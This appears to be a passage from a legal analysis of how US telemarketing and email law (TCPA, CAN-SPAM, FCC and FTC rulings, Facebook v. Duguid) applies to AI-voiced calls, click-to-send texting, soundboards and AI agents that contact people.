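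All of this matters only when a TCPA restriction applies. The voice restrictions don't apply to a call to a clinic's ordinary office landline, but they could apply to a call to a dentist who takes bookings on her mobile phone.

### Email

The CAN-SPAM Act of 2003, the federal statute on commercial email, defines "initiate" broadly. A company initiates an email if it originates or transmits the message, or if it procures someone else to do so, such as by paying or inducing them. Several companies can initiate the same email. The definition does not depend on whether a human pressed "send".

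So in the sales campaign, the manager's company initiates the promotional emails whether its own agent sends them or it pays a vendor whose agent does. Whether the vendor also initiates them is less clear. The statute excludes "routine conveyance", in which a service automatically carries an email for which another person has identified the recipients or provided their addresses. An ordinary email host fits that description. A vendor whose agent finds the prospects by itself would have trouble claiming the exclusion, because no other person identified them. Whoever chooses the recipients can be responsible, as in the FCC's app cases.

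CAN-SPAM mostly regulates how companies send advertising by email. It lets recipients opt out but doesn't require their prior consent, as the TCPA does. If the agent in the dentist errand emailed the clinics instead of phoning them, CAN-SPAM would have little relevance, because a request for an appointment isn't an advertisement.

### Lawsuits over AI calls

An AI sales call may involve a business that wants customers, a platform that places the call and a developer whose model generates the words. TCPAWorld's *NOT MINIMAL* (2025) reports that callers want the platform to count as the initiator, while the platform wants to count as a mere conduit. It discusses *Saunders v. Dyck-O'Neal*, in which a Michigan federal court held in February 2025 that a business could be liable for a voicemail even though a platform had sent it.

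Plaintiffs usually sue the business first. A February 2026 complaint accuses the lender Mortgage One Funding of using an artificial voice to pitch refinancing. According to Inman's *Class Action Accuses Lender Of Unsolicited AI-Generated Cold Calls* (2026), it alleges that the lender placed the calls either directly or through telemarketers, which shows how little a recipient may know about who was behind a call. Another suit targets three law firms whose AI agent, the plaintiff says, kept trying to sell her legal services after she repeatedly answered "no". National Law Review's *AI Robocalls, TCPA, and Texas Converge in Class Action* describes that case as still pending. Neither account reports a finding about who initiated the calls.

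Courts have let plaintiffs use circumstantial evidence to show who initiated a call. National Law Review's *SOLICITATION REQUIRES A SALE* describes a case in which a robot voice named "Jessica" phoned a man named Dobronski, asked about his debts and passed him to a human named Jacob, who passed him to a woman named Orozco. The first two said they were from "Debt Relief Group". Orozco worked for a company called Credit & Debt, already had the information Dobronski had given the other two, and later emailed him from a company address. On September 18, 2026, a Michigan federal court found it plausible that Credit & Debt had initiated the call, but dismissed the claim against Orozco herself.

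Four days later, a California court used similar reasoning about texts that mentioned a woman's temporary car insurance and its expiry date. According to National Law Review's *CAUGHT BETWEEN DEALER AND CUSTOMER*, only the dealership that sold her the car and the insurance administrator had that information, so the administrator had plausibly sent the texts. The court had earlier dismissed the company whose insurance the texts advertised because the plaintiff hadn't adequately alleged that it sent them or was responsible for whoever did, so profiting from a message is evidently not the same as initiating it. The case didn't involve AI, but the court's method would suit texts that an agent writes from a customer file, since the details in them may show whose file the agent used.

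A business can also be liable for calls it did not initiate if the caller was its legal agent, meaning someone with authority to act for it. The Seventh Circuit allowed such a claim against an insurer to proceed in 2021, as Jenner & Block's *The Ninth and Seventh Circuits Revive Robocall Suits Under the TCPA* (2021) explains. The plaintiff alleged that the insurer authorized the telemarketers' robocalls or later accepted them. A company that hires a vendor to run AI calls may therefore be liable even if it proves that the vendor dialed.

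The most informative ruling on platforms concerns calls that Steve Kramer, a political consultant, arranged to nearly 10,000 New Hampshire voters before the 2024 primary, using a fake voice of President Biden. Voice Broadcasting and Life Corporation supplied the technology and infrastructure but argued that they had not initiated the calls. The court assumed that neither company had physically placed them but still refused to dismiss the case, according to National Law Review's *NEW HAMPSHIRE DEEPFAKE SCANDAL TCPA LAWSUIT* (2025). Voice Broadcasting had allegedly helped Kramer refine the message and suggested a false opt-out that sent recipients to a Democratic leader's personal phone. Life Corporation had allegedly delivered thousands of the calls. The court said the companies' liability could depend on what they knew and how deeply they were involved.

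That decision, in March 2025, let the plaintiffs continue their case, the advocacy group Free Speech For People (2025) reported. It did not find the companies liable, and it gives little guidance about a phone carrier that merely transmits AI calls. The plaintiffs had sued one such carrier, Lingo Telecom, but the two sides ended that part of the case by agreement in the League of Women Voters' *JOINT STIPULATION OF DISMISSAL WITH PREJUDICE* (2025).

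The developer of the model is a step further from the recipient. In *Lowry v. OpenAI*, a Virginia consumer seeks to hold OpenAI directly liable for texts that came through Fresh Start Group, using numbers from Twilio, a communications platform. TCPAWorld's *OPENAI LIABLE FOR ROBOCALLS/TEXTS* (2025) says that the proposed class includes everyone in the country on the do-not-call list who received marketing generated on an OpenAI platform without consenting to OpenAI's sending it. The post guesses at the number of calls to put the theoretical exposure above a trillion dollars, and predicts that such a broad class would never succeed. It says the suit might have merit, however, if OpenAI "knew or should have known" that customers were constantly using its products to break the law. The FCC's factor is narrower because it covers only whether a platform *knowingly* allowed unlawful use.

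OpenAI might also argue that selling access to a model isn't offering a calling service. A similar argument worked for WinRed, which processes political donations. Dobronski, the man whom "Jessica" phoned, had also sued WinRed over campaign texts marked "Powered By WinRed". Mondaq's *WINRED WINS!* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a Michigan federal court declined to apply the test of a platform's involvement because WinRed provided only a payment platform. A model that writes the message is more closely involved in the contact than a payment processor is, so the ruling doesn't settle the question for OpenAI. Google and Meta would find this defense even harder to use for Call for Me and Muse, since each company offers both the calling product and the AI behind it.

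## The human intervention test for dialing and texting

Under the TCPA's autodialer restriction, whether the sender of a text needed consent depends on the equipment that sent it, not just on who initiated it. Companies that sell click-to-send texting software have long argued that it can't be an autodialer because a person has to press a button for every message.

For years the FCC and several courts agreed that human intervention was important but disagreed about what the human had to do. In 2021 the Supreme Court defined autodialers on a different basis, so under federal law a worker's click now matters much less than it did when the industry first hired people to click.

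### The definition of an autodialer

The statute, as published on govinfo, defines an autodialer as equipment that can "store or produce" phone numbers using a random or sequential number generator, and can dial them. A sequential generator might produce 555-0100, then 555-0101, while a random one makes up the digits. The definition doesn't mention any role for people.

The FCC at first focused on where the numbers came from. In 1992 it said speed dialing was outside the restriction because a phone with stored favorites doesn't generate numbers randomly or in sequence. But telemarketers increasingly worked from lists of customers and prospects. Many used predictive dialers, which call numbers from a list and try to time the calls so that somebody answers just as a worker becomes free.

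In 2003 the FCC decided that a predictive dialer could be an autodialer. Reed Smith (2013), a law firm's client alert, explains that a machine loaded with an ordinary list counted if it could generate random or sequential numbers, even if nobody used that capacity. The FCC reaffirmed its position on predictive dialers in 2008. In the 2003 order, the FCC also described the basic function of an autodialer as to "dial numbers without human intervention".

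This description became important because the FCC had interpreted the rest of the definition so that a machine that dials from a list could be an autodialer. The source of the numbers no longer separated an autodialer from an ordinary phone with a contact list, so the difference had to be that a person dials the ordinary phone. By 2016 the FCC was telling political campaigns that "only manually placed text messages" were allowed without consent.

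The definition of an autodialer became less certain in 2018, when a federal appeals court vacated parts of a broader reading that the FCC had adopted in 2015. The FCC never settled on a replacement, and other appeals courts divided over whether equipment that dialed from a stored list qualified. The Ninth and Second Circuits held that it did, while the Seventh Circuit disagreed, as did the Eleventh in *Glasser v. Hilton Grand Vacations* (2020). The Congressional Research Service's *What Is An Autodialer?* attributed the uncertainty to a 1991 definition written for technology that had since changed greatly.

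### When the person has to act

People write the message, make the list, and turn on the machine, so "without human intervention" can't mean that no human was ever involved. The courts had to decide whether this earlier work counted as human intervention or whether someone had to act when each number was dialed.

The Second Circuit considered the human intervention test in *Duran v. La Boom Disco* in April 2020. The defendant argued that its texting programs weren't autodialers because a person had to click "send". The court said that someone who clicks "send" may be instructing the system to dial, but isn't dialing the numbers himself. If a click counted as dialing, it reasoned, hardly any system would be automatic, because a person always has to operate at least an "on" switch.

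The Seventh Circuit had taken a similar view of timing in *Blow v. Bijora* (2017). People had drafted the texts, decided when they should go out, and pressed a button to send or schedule them. The court still considered human involvement "unnecessary at the precise point of action barred by the TCPA", when technology sent the texts to hundreds or thousands of phones at once. In 2013, a federal court in Washington state had treated a delay between a customer's use of a taxi service and the arrival of a text as one of several signs of an autodialer.

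On this view, neither building the list nor approving the campaign counts as intervention. The manager in the sales campaign could spend a month refining her instructions to the agent, and that work still wouldn't count, because she isn't there when the agent sends a text.

The click-to-send worker is a harder case because she acts at the right moment for every recipient. *Duran* suggests that her click isn't dialing either. But the court was discussing programs in which one click could reach many people, and its argument about the "on" switch is much weaker when each click sends a single text. When someone taps a friend's name on a mobile phone, the software also fills in the number, yet few people would say that the phone dialed by itself.

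Consumer Federation of America's *Comments on Interpretation of TCPA in Light of ACA International* (2018) describes click-to-dial "clicker systems", in which one person repeatedly clicks a button to launch calls for a group of other workers, who talk to whoever answers. The consumer groups behind the comments wanted the FCC to shut these systems down as evasions. The AI interview works the same way, except that an AI voice replaces the workers who talk.

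A clicker of this kind satisfies a rule that a person must act when the number is dialed, even if she has no idea what the call is about. A stricter rule is hard to find in the statute. If the person who dials also had to talk, a secretary who places a call and hands the phone to her boss would fail the test too. In effect, the consumer groups objected that the clicker's act is worthless to the recipient, and a definition of dialing equipment is an awkward place to address that.

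### The P2P Alliance ruling

In May 2018 the P2P Alliance, a coalition of providers and users of click-to-send texting, asked the FCC to confirm that the TCPA's restrictions didn't apply to its members' texts. The agency's Consumer and Governmental Affairs Bureau answered in *Rules and Regulations Implementing the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991* (2020). The Bureau ruled that a platform is not an autodialer if it can't send a text without a person "actively and affirmatively manually dialing each one". It also ruled that the number of texts a platform sends is "not probative", meaning that volume isn't evidence of whether the platform is an autodialer.

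The test clearly requires a person to act at the moment of dialing for every number, but it requires little else. The Alliance had described workers who could send a prepared script, edit it, or write their own message. The Bureau repeated this when it described the platforms but didn't include it in the test. A worker who can't edit the message or skip a recipient would satisfy the test, provided that the system couldn't send anything without her.

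The ruling is also of limited use to texting companies because the Bureau did not decide whether any actual platform was an autodialer. It had too few facts to tell whether the platforms worked as the Alliance claimed. It didn't explain what "manually dialing" means, either. The Alliance had said that a person must dial each recipient's number and transmit each message, which sounds like two acts, but in click-to-send texting the software supplies the number and the worker presses one button. The whole industry passes the test if that press counts as dialing, but much of it could fail if dialing means entering or at least choosing a number.

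The Bureau quoted the FCC's 2016 advice twice, first in full and then without the word "only", a small change that favored the industry. Under the full sentence, automatic texts without consent were unlawful, but texts sent with human involvement weren't necessarily lawful. Omitting "only" makes it easier to read the sentence as saying that they all were.

The NAACP, Vote.org and other groups that wanted to reach students or voters by text supported the petition. The Bureau held that Congress had restricted particular equipment and voices and had never meant to stop every unwanted call. It also reminded senders that they could avoid the dispute by getting consent, and that someone who knowingly gives out a number for a particular purpose has in effect agreed to calls for that purpose.

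Callers soon tried to stretch the ruling. AAPC, a trade association for political consultants, called it very important for "click to call" systems, and the ruling's reference to "calls or texts" does support applying it to them. But AAPC's quotation from the ruling ends with a sentence that isn't in the ruling. That sentence says a system is not an autodialer if a human must "initiate" each text. Initiating is broader than dialing. Under the FCC's app decisions, a YouMail user initiated texts that went out while he was doing something else. AAPC also warned its members that the ruling did not protect prerecorded voice calls, a limit that would matter to the AI interview too.

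### The consumer groups' challenge

Consumer groups had opposed the petition from the start. In Consumer Federation of America's *P2P Ex Parte* (2019), they told the FCC that it lacked the technical information to judge the platforms and would be relying on the industry's word. On July 24, a month after the Bureau's ruling, they filed the National Consumer Law Center's *Application for Review of Action Taken Pursuant to Delegated Authority* (2020), asking the full Commission to overturn it.

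The application described the worker's job very differently than the Alliance did. Citing vendors' websites and press reports, the groups said that software fills names and numbers into a form message, and that volunteers apparently have no say over the wording, timing or who is on the list. One vendor advertised 200 messages a minute and another 1,500 an hour. An Arizona elections lawyer had told a television station that it was fair to say the apps "were created to get around the laws" on automatic texts. The groups concluded that the person's role was "so vanishingly small as to be meaningless".

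The advertisements show only what a product can do at its fastest, and one lawyer's remark doesn't establish what every vendor intended. Still, the Alliance's description of workers composing personal messages is hard to reconcile with a rate of several messages a second. The Bureau left the dispute unresolved, though it could have asked for logs or a demonstration.

The groups had a good point about volume. The Bureau called it "not probative" in one paragraph and "not determinative" in another, which mean different things. Sending many texts doesn't prove that a machine dialed them, since a campaign could have many volunteers. But if a company with three workers sends a million texts a day, that number is strong evidence against its claim that they dialed each one by hand, and few courts would ignore it.

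The groups' argument from *Duran* was weaker. They said the Second Circuit had already held that such a platform was an autodialer, and the Bureau should certainly have discussed the case. But they treated a program that sends to many people on one click as equivalent to one that needs a click for each person.

The groups also used the Bureau's own wording against it. When a recipient replies STOP, click-to-send systems typically send an instant, automatic confirmation. The groups took this as proof that the systems have the capacity to text without a human. The FCC had already said that such a confirmation isn't itself a violation, and penalizing a company for acknowledging an opt-out quickly seems odd. But the Bureau's test covers only platforms that can't send a text without manual dialing, so a system with automatic confirmations fails a literal reading of the test.

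The groups also pointed out that mobile carriers classified texts the same way whether or not a person clicked to send each one. CTIA, the wireless industry's trade association, reserved the label "person-to-person" for ordinary conversations between consumers and put campaign texts in the same category as airline alerts and bank notices. Carriers required senders in that category to get recipients' consent before using their mass-texting services. A campaign could therefore show that it didn't use an autodialer and still have carriers refuse to deliver its messages.

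The full Commission never ruled on the application. In October 2025 it announced that it planned to dismiss 13 old filings that nobody had pursued for years, unless the parties objected. The consumer groups did not object, and the FCC's *Consumer and Governmental Affairs Bureau Dismisses Eleven Petitions for Reconsideration* (2026) dismissed their application on May 12, 2026, along with ten other filings. The dismissal was with prejudice, which permanently ended the application. The Bureau gave only the general reason that changes in technology, consumer preferences or regulation had made the requests moot or outdated. In August the Bureau proposed dismissing another 24, according to the FCC's *Consumer and Governmental Affairs Bureau Seeks to Dismiss Twenty-Four Mooted or Outdated* (2026), including one that the US Chamber of Commerce's legal reform institute had filed on the same day as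 the P2P Alliance's petition.

The 2020 ruling therefore remained in place without a decision on whether it was correct. TCPAWorld's *FCC Dismisses 11 TCPA-related Petitions* (2026) commented that the Supreme Court had largely overshadowed the issue.

### Facebook v. Duguid

In *Facebook v. Duguid*, decided on April 1, 2021, the Supreme Court considered unsolicited texts that Facebook had sent to a mobile number in its database. The Court ruled unanimously for Facebook and adopted a narrow definition of an autodialer (Shanor, *Supreme Court sides with Facebook in narrowing the federal robocall ban*).

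The dispute was mostly about grammar. The statute covers equipment that can "store or produce" numbers "using a random or sequential number generator". If the last phrase applies only to "produce", any machine that stores a list and dials it is an autodialer. If it applies to both verbs, an autodialer must use such a generator to store or produce the numbers. The Justice Department (2020) had argued for the second reading, and the Court adopted it. Software that simply texts people on a customer list is therefore outside the definition.

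In a footnote, the Court also declined to decide how much automation is too much. It didn't need to, because under its reading a system without a number generator isn't an autodialer, even if it runs without human intervention. This is much closer to the FCC's 1992 reasoning about speed dialing than to its 2003 reasoning.

Besides its argument about manual dialing, the P2P Alliance argued in its petition that its members' platforms lacked the capacity to generate random or sequential numbers. If that was true, they fall outside the autodialer definition under *Duguid* whether or not anyone presses a button. A campaign with its own list could replace the worker with a program that presses "send," and the federal autodialer restriction still wouldn't apply.

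Lawyers who defend callers disagreed about how this affected the human intervention test. Troutman (2021), in *Months after TCPA ruling, footnote leaves long, troublesome tail*, called human intervention the "former bedrock" of TCPA law and complained that another of the opinion's footnotes, number 7, had undermined it. That footnote discusses equipment that uses a number generator to choose the order for calling numbers on an existing list. Plaintiffs cited the footnote to argue that a texting program could still be an autodialer if it shuffled their numbers.

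A California court reached the opposite result that December. Lawrence Pascal had sued a company called Concentra over texts it sent through an app named Textedly. The court found that the app had contacted people in the order in which Concentra uploaded their numbers, and ruled that it wasn't an autodialer. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Human Intervention Still Answers the Call* (2021) welcomed the result and said that evidence of human intervention "continues to pay dividends". But if the order of the list was enough to decide the case, Concentra would have won without any human intervention. The advice is still plausible for a company facing a lawsuit, which will want every defense it can get.

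### Where human intervention still matters

The test still has a role when equipment generates numbers. The second half of the statutory definition requires that the equipment also be able to dial the numbers it stores or produces. If software makes up random mobile numbers and a worker has to dial each one, the caller can argue that the equipment doesn't meet this requirement.

Survey research is the obvious example, because pollsters often want a random sample of phone numbers. If the research firm in the AI interview picked people from its own records, there is no autodialer under *Duguid*, with or without the worker's click. If its software generated their numbers at random, the click may be the firm's main defense to the autodialer claim. The old questions then matter again, including whether clicking is dialing and whether the system could have dialed without her. The 2020 ruling would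 help the firm, but since *McLaughlin* a district court doesn't have to follow it.

AI agents also make "capacity" harder to apply. An agent that can write and run code could produce a list of random phone numbers in seconds if asked. A plaintiff might argue that the agent therefore has the capacity to use a random number generator, even if it has only ever called three dental clinics. That argument would cover almost any computer. The consumer groups faced the same difficulty in 2018, when they asked the FCC to read "capacity" broadly and had to propose an exception for ordinary smartphone use. A court would probably want evidence that the calling system was set up to generate numbers, but an agent that chooses its own methods might start generating them without being set up to do so.

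Under *Duguid*, though, most agents are not autodialers, because they find people's real numbers instead of generating them. This is true even of the agent in the sales campaign, which researches its prospects, decides whom to text and writes each message without a human seeing any of it. The more carefully the software chooses its targets, the less it resembles the machine that Congress described in 1991. Recipients have kept most of their protection against random dialing, which few companies need any more, but they have lost a good deal of protection against automated contact from people who know their names.

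### State laws and federal bills

Some states define automation without relying on number generators. In 2021 Florida began to require prior written consent for sales calls and texts that use "an automated system for the selection or dialing of telephone numbers". Oklahoma adopted similar wording in 2022. A recipient can sue under either law.

Unlike the federal definition, the word "selection" in Florida's law covers software that decides which customer to text next, even if it takes the number from a list. Because the original law said "or", automated selection was enough by itself, so a shop could have lost the case even though a worker pressed "send" for each text. In 2023 Florida's legislature changed "or" to "and". A seller there can now argue that the worker's press makes the dialing manual, which brings back the question that the P2P Alliance ruling left open.

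Two federal bills, the QUIET Act and the Do Not Disturb Act, would exempt equipment that needs "substantial human intervention" to make a call or send a text. The word "substantial" is clearly meant to exclude people who only click to send each message, but it could refer to the amount of work or to its importance. A volunteer who presses a button 1,500 times an hour does a lot of work but makes no decisions. Someone who reviews a list of ten people, removes two and presses "send" once does very little work but changes who gets the message.

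Either reading would depend on what the equipment requires of a person, even if a conscientious person does more. If a worker reads every text before sending it, but the software would have accepted her click even if she hadn't, it is hard to say that the equipment required more than a click. And because the exemption concerns the making of a call, nothing that happens afterwards would count. The soundboard worker, who listens throughout the call and chooses every reply, would have to qualify through her dialing alone.

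The table applies three of these tests to the five arrangements. It covers only dialing and sending, so a "no" doesn't mean the contact is lawful. The separate restriction on artificial and prerecorded voices could still apply to the AI interview, the soundboard call and the dentist errand.

| Arrangement | Does a person dial or send each one? (2020 ruling) | Is there an autodialer? (*Duguid*) | Is there automated selection and dialing? (Florida, sales contacts only) |
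|---|---|---|---|
| AI interview | Yes, by clicking | Only if software generated the numbers | Not a sales call |
| Click-to-send texting | Yes, if a press counts as dialing | No, because the campaign supplies its own list | Not a sales text, though a shop's would be |
| Soundboard call | Yes | No, if the call center works from an ordinary list | No, because the worker dials |
| Dentist errand | No | No, because the agent looks up real clinics | Not a sales call |
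| Sales campaign | No | No, unless the agent generates numbers | Probably yes for the texts |

The 2020 ruling and *Duguid* differ most on the last two arrangements, where nobody dials. A texting company that followed only the Bureau's ruling would keep workers to click to send its texts. A company that followed only *Duguid* would not need them, but Florida law could still restrict its texts to customers there, and its carrier could still ask for proof of consent.

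### The Shields petition

On May 21, 2026, nine days after the FCC dismissed the consumer groups' application, Joe Shields raised much the same question in a petition. He asked the FCC to declare that a click-to-send system is an autodialer if it transmits thousands of texts an hour by using "a perfunctory human being for the sole purpose of clicking" a send button. The FCC's *Consumer and Governmental Affairs Bureau Seeks Comment on Petition for Expedited Waiver* (2026) invited comments on September 4. The notice also covered a request from the Club for Growth, a conservative political group, to allow AI-voiced political calls without consent.

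Shields's wording goes further than earlier tests because it concerns the quality of the human act. Under the 2020 ruling, it is enough for a person to do something for each message. Under Shields's proposal, the FCC would also have to decide whether that act is more than a formality. That question is sensible, because a rule shouldn't credit an employer for the presence of a worker who can't stop a text.

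However, companies could easily adapt to the proposed wording. In the click-to-send arrangement, the worker also answers replies, so she isn't there for the "sole purpose" of clicking. An employer whose workers only clicked could give them a few replies to answer and say that the rule no longer applied, though recipients would still get the same text at the same speed. A better test would have to concern what the worker can do about a message before it is sent, such as dropping a name from the list, since answering replies doesn't help anyone who never wanted the text.

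"Thousands of text messages per hour" is easier to measure, but it conflicts with the Bureau's statement that volume isn't probative. The FCC could grant the petition and keep the 2020 test, since the Bureau never decided whether pressing "send" is manual dialing. The FCC could now decide that it isn't, or that a press every second or two is too mechanical to count. Either decision would at least make the ruling clear to companies.

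*Duguid* is a more serious obstacle, because the Supreme Court held that software that automatically texts the people on a list isn't an autodialer unless it uses a random or sequential number generator. Even if the FCC agreed that the clicker's role is perfunctory and disregarded her, the software would still have to meet that requirement. Shields's declaration could matter for a platform that does generate numbers, but a typical political campaign texts voters from a file.

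After *McLaughlin*, district courts could also decline to follow a favorable ruling. Congress would probably have to change the definition, as the "substantial human intervention" bills propose, to cover ordinary click-to-send texting. Reply comments were due on October 19, 2026, and the petition appears to be still pending.

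## When an artificial voice does the talking

In the AI interview, the worker's click may mean that the TCPA's autodialer restriction doesn't apply to the research firm. But the TCPA separately restricts artificial and prerecorded voices, and an AI voice asks the questions. Even with the worker's click, the firm still needs the recipient's consent unless an exemption applies.

Recipients have good reason to care more about whether a person or a program is speaking than about which one dialed. A woman who answers her phone at dinner can't tell whether a worker or a program dialed it, and the call interrupts her meal either way. The voice affects the rest of the call, because a live caller may notice that she is confused or upset.

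Live callers also limit how many people a campaign can reach. A volunteer who holds ten-minute conversations can talk to six people an hour. If an AI voice takes over whenever somebody answers, the same volunteer could still dial every call but start 360 an hour by clicking once every ten seconds.

### The FCC's 2024 ruling on AI voices

Congress didn't define "artificial" or "prerecorded voice" in the TCPA. In February 2024, the FCC explained how the terms apply to AI. Its *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024) classifies AI voice messages as artificial "because a person is not speaking them", whether the voice is invented or cloned from a real person. It also classifies the voice as prerecorded when an AI system plays recordings. No commenter opposed these conclusions. The Ninth Circuit had given the FCC some support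 in 2023, when it said that an artificial voice could include one "originated by artificial intelligence".

The FCC based its decision on who is speaking, regardless of who is in control. The agency refused to exempt technology said to be as good as a live agent. It accepted that some AI calls neither deceive nor annoy people, but held that recipients should choose whether to get them. Under the TCPA, an AI interviewer that apologizes and hangs up when somebody sounds upset therefore needs the same consent as one that carries on with its questions, even though the first is much better at tracking the recipient's reasons.

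A test based on the voice is crude but practical, because a recipient can hear the voice but can't inspect the caller's software or find out how closely anyone supervises it. This advantage will shrink as AI voices improve. She may not realize that she has been talking to one, and would then need the caller's own records to prove it.

Besides getting consent, callers who use an artificial or prerecorded voice must follow FCC rules on what the message includes. It must begin by identifying the business or person responsible for the call, and a sales message must also offer a way to opt out. Neither rule requires the caller to disclose that an AI is speaking. When Muse phoned the Volvo dealership, it named the person it was calling for but never said outright that it was an AI, which is about as much as the identification rule would require.

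Since *McLaughlin*, a district court has been free to reject the FCC's reading, but a caller would struggle to persuade one that a synthesized voice isn't artificial. Callers have a slightly better argument about landlines. The statute, as quoted in the National Consumer Law Center's comments to the FCC, restricts using such a voice "to deliver a message" in calls to homes. Those words don't appear in the part about mobile phones. A research firm could argue that its AI only asks questions and delivers no message.

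The FCC's consumer bureau had already read the phrase broadly in 2020. It decided that "soundboard callers use a prerecorded voice to deliver a message", as JD Supra's *New Year, New Rules* reports, even though a soundboard call goes back and forth like a conversation.

### The FTC's change of mind about soundboards

Unlike the AI interview, a soundboard call keeps a worker on the line for the whole conversation, and she plays recordings instead of speaking. The federal judge Mehta (2017) noted in *Memorandum Opinion* that she can also break in and answer in her own voice if no recording fits.

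The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) considered these calls under its own Telemarketing Sales Rule, which is separate from the TCPA. In 2008 it barred telemarketers from delivering prerecorded messages by phone unless the recipient had agreed in writing, and it rejected an industry proposal to allow recordings that let people opt out interactively. A company called Call Assistant then asked whether the rule applied to its soundboard. FTC staff (2009) replied that it didn't, because a live agent controlled what the recipient heard and could respond to her questions and demands.

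According to the *Brief of the Federal Trade Commission* (2017), the agency's staff had relied on Call Assistant's assurances that its agents would hear every word the recipient said and would stay on the call from beginning to end. The staff thought such calls would be "virtually indistinguishable" from calls by live operators.

These assurances roughly match epistemic access and causal power, two of Sterz and colleagues' conditions for effective oversight. For seven years, the staff's position depended on what the human contributed to the call.

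Many companies did not use soundboards the way Call Assistant had described. The FTC (2018) later recounted that consumers complained of getting no proper answers, even when they asked for a live agent. The FTC also learned that operators often handled several calls at once, which meant they could not hear everything each consumer said.

In November 2016, FTC staff wrote to Call Assistant's former chief executive to withdraw the earlier opinion. They now considered a soundboard call a robocall, mainly because it delivers a prerecorded message, as the wording of the rule requires. They added that they would have reached the same conclusion if agents had handled only one call at a time. An agent could still press a button to play an offer, wait for the recipient to say "yes", and pass her to a salesperson, and it would make little difference to her whether the agent or a computer had pressed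 the button.

This example describes a soundboard at its worst. An attentive agent who plays the right clip and speaks up when no clip fits serves the recipient much better. But FTC staff had already tried an approach that rewarded attentive agents, and inattentive ones benefited too. A consumer can't see how many calls an agent is handling and only finds out when the agent answers badly. It is far easier to establish whether a call uses a recording than whether the agent is paying attention.

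The change hurt companies that had relied on the 2009 letter when they invested in soundboards. Their trade group, the Soundboard Association, sued the FTC. Mehta ruled against the association in April 2017, and a year later an appeals court dismissed the challenge because a staff letter wasn't a final decision that courts could review. PACE (2019), a trade association for contact centers, told the Supreme Court that businesses had to abandon soundboards and lay off employees, or risk penalties of $40,000 per call.

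The litigation did little to test the staff's interpretation of the rule, because the Soundboard Association told the district court that it wasn't challenging the interpretation as arbitrary and argued mostly about procedure and free speech.

### Why choosing the clips was not enough

The industry also needed the FCC's support, because the TCPA's restriction on prerecorded voices applied whatever the FTC decided. NorthStar, which sells alarm systems, and Yodel Technologies, which made soundboard calls, both asked the FCC for help.

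Yodel's September 2019 petition emphasized that soundboard technology allowed "a high degree of human interaction", as quoted in Mintz's *TCPA Regulatory Update* (2019). A human operator selected each clip in real time. According to National Law Review, Yodel also argued that the FCC's 1992 order on the TCPA had implied that a prerecorded message meant one prerecorded in full. Mondaq's *Does Use of Soundboard Technology Violate the TCPA* adds an argument from an earlier Ninth Circuit decision, which criticized telemarketing calls that can't interact with customers "except in preprogrammed ways".

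The argument is somewhat persuasive. An ordinary recording is objectionable largely because it keeps playing whatever the recipient says, whereas during a soundboard call a person is listening and can stop it.

However, Yodel had described what the technology allowed, and a court had just examined how the agents used it. In *Braver v. NorthStar*, an Oklahoma federal court found in July 2019 that Yodel's calls needed consent, as the National Consumer Law Center pointed out in opposing the petition. According to National Law Review, the agents followed a script and had to press buttons in a certain order, and every call opened with a recording in which "Amy", a security advisor, asked whether the recipient could hear her. The court did not think the TCPA prohibited all soundboard calls, but it considered the amount of human interaction largely irrelevant here because each call began with a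 recording.

The statute's wording was also a problem. The National Consumer Law Center accused NorthStar of confusing a prerecorded message with a message that uses a prerecorded voice. Congress restricted the use of the voice. A conversation that a worker assembles from forty clips isn't a prerecorded message in the usual sense, but the recipient hears a prerecorded voice in every clip.

The FCC's consumer bureau rejected both petitions on December 18, 2020, in *Consumer and Governmental Affairs Bureau Denies TCPA Petitions from NorthStar Alarm*. It held that a live agent who selects the recordings "does not negate the clear statutory prohibition" on starting a call with a prerecorded or artificial voice. The bureau made no exception for soundboards with real interaction, though the Oklahoma court had left some room for one.

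Under the same bureau's P2P Alliance ruling, six months earlier, a texting platform could avoid the autodialer restriction if a worker had to dial each message manually, whether or not she read it. The soundboard ruling gave employers no similar relief, even when a worker listened to the whole conversation and chose every reply. The two rulings are consistent as readings of the statute, because human intervention affects whether equipment dials automatically but not whether a voice is recorded. Together, though, they favor the arrangement that gives the worker less control.

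This gives companies a poor incentive, because a firm that needs consent for both soundboard calls and fully automated AI calls has no reason under the TCPA to keep paying someone to listen. The requirement still allows a company to employ attentive soundboard workers to call customers who have agreed to recorded calls.

In 2024 the full Commission applied the bureau's reasoning to AI. Inside Global Tech's *FCC Confirms TCPA Artificial or Prerecorded Voice Restrictions Apply to AI Technologies* (2024) reads the ruling as covering calls in which a live agent controls the artificial voice. Under that reading, an employer needs the consent of the person called even if a worker types every reply the AI voice speaks.

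In the opposite arrangement, an AI model would listen to the recipient and write replies for a worker to read aloud without thinking about them. The recipient would hear a live human voice, so the restriction on artificial voices wouldn't apply. The worker would contribute less judgment than a soundboard agent, and the recipient might be more easily misled because she could tell she was speaking to a real person.

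### The proposal to disclose AI calls

In August 2024 the FCC proposed rules that could cover that arrangement. The proposal, the FCC's *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers From Unwanted Robocalls* (2024), appeared in the Federal Register that September under the same title as the February ruling. Its definition of an "AI-generated call", which AAPC (2024) quotes in its comments, has two main parts. The caller must use computational technology to generate an artificial or prerecorded voice, or a text. That technology must also process natural language and produce content for communicating with the person called. The FCC listed machine learning, predictive algorithms and large language models as examples.

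When asking for consent, callers would have to make clear that it might cover AI-generated calls. They would also have to disclose their use of AI at the start of each call, according to FedScoop's *New FCC rules would require AI disclosures from robocallers*. The FCC wanted to protect people with disabilities who use AI to make calls. This exception is sensible because someone who can't speak and types her side of a conversation uses a voice that counts as artificial under the February ruling.

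The next table compares five ways to divide the work of talking. The last column contains judgments based on the proposed definition, which the FCC hasn't applied to these cases.

| What happens on the call | Who chooses the words | Restricted voice under the TCPA? | "AI-generated call" under the 2024 proposal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A worker talks freely | Worker | No | No |
| A worker reads out an AI model's replies | Model | No | Arguably, because the model generates the text |
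| A worker plays recordings of a person | Worker, from the clips available | Yes | Probably not, if no AI is involved |
| A worker types and an AI voice speaks | Worker | Yes | Probably, apart from disability uses |
| An AI model converses in an AI voice | Model | Yes | Yes |

Bloomberg Law's *Political Consultants Fight FCC Move to Restrict AI Robocalls* reports that Consumer Reports and AARP, which represents older Americans, supported the proposal. AARP thought a disclosure would make people more alert to fraud. AAPC, the political consultants' association, objected that the definition was too broad and that the rules would place heavy financial burdens on campaigns.

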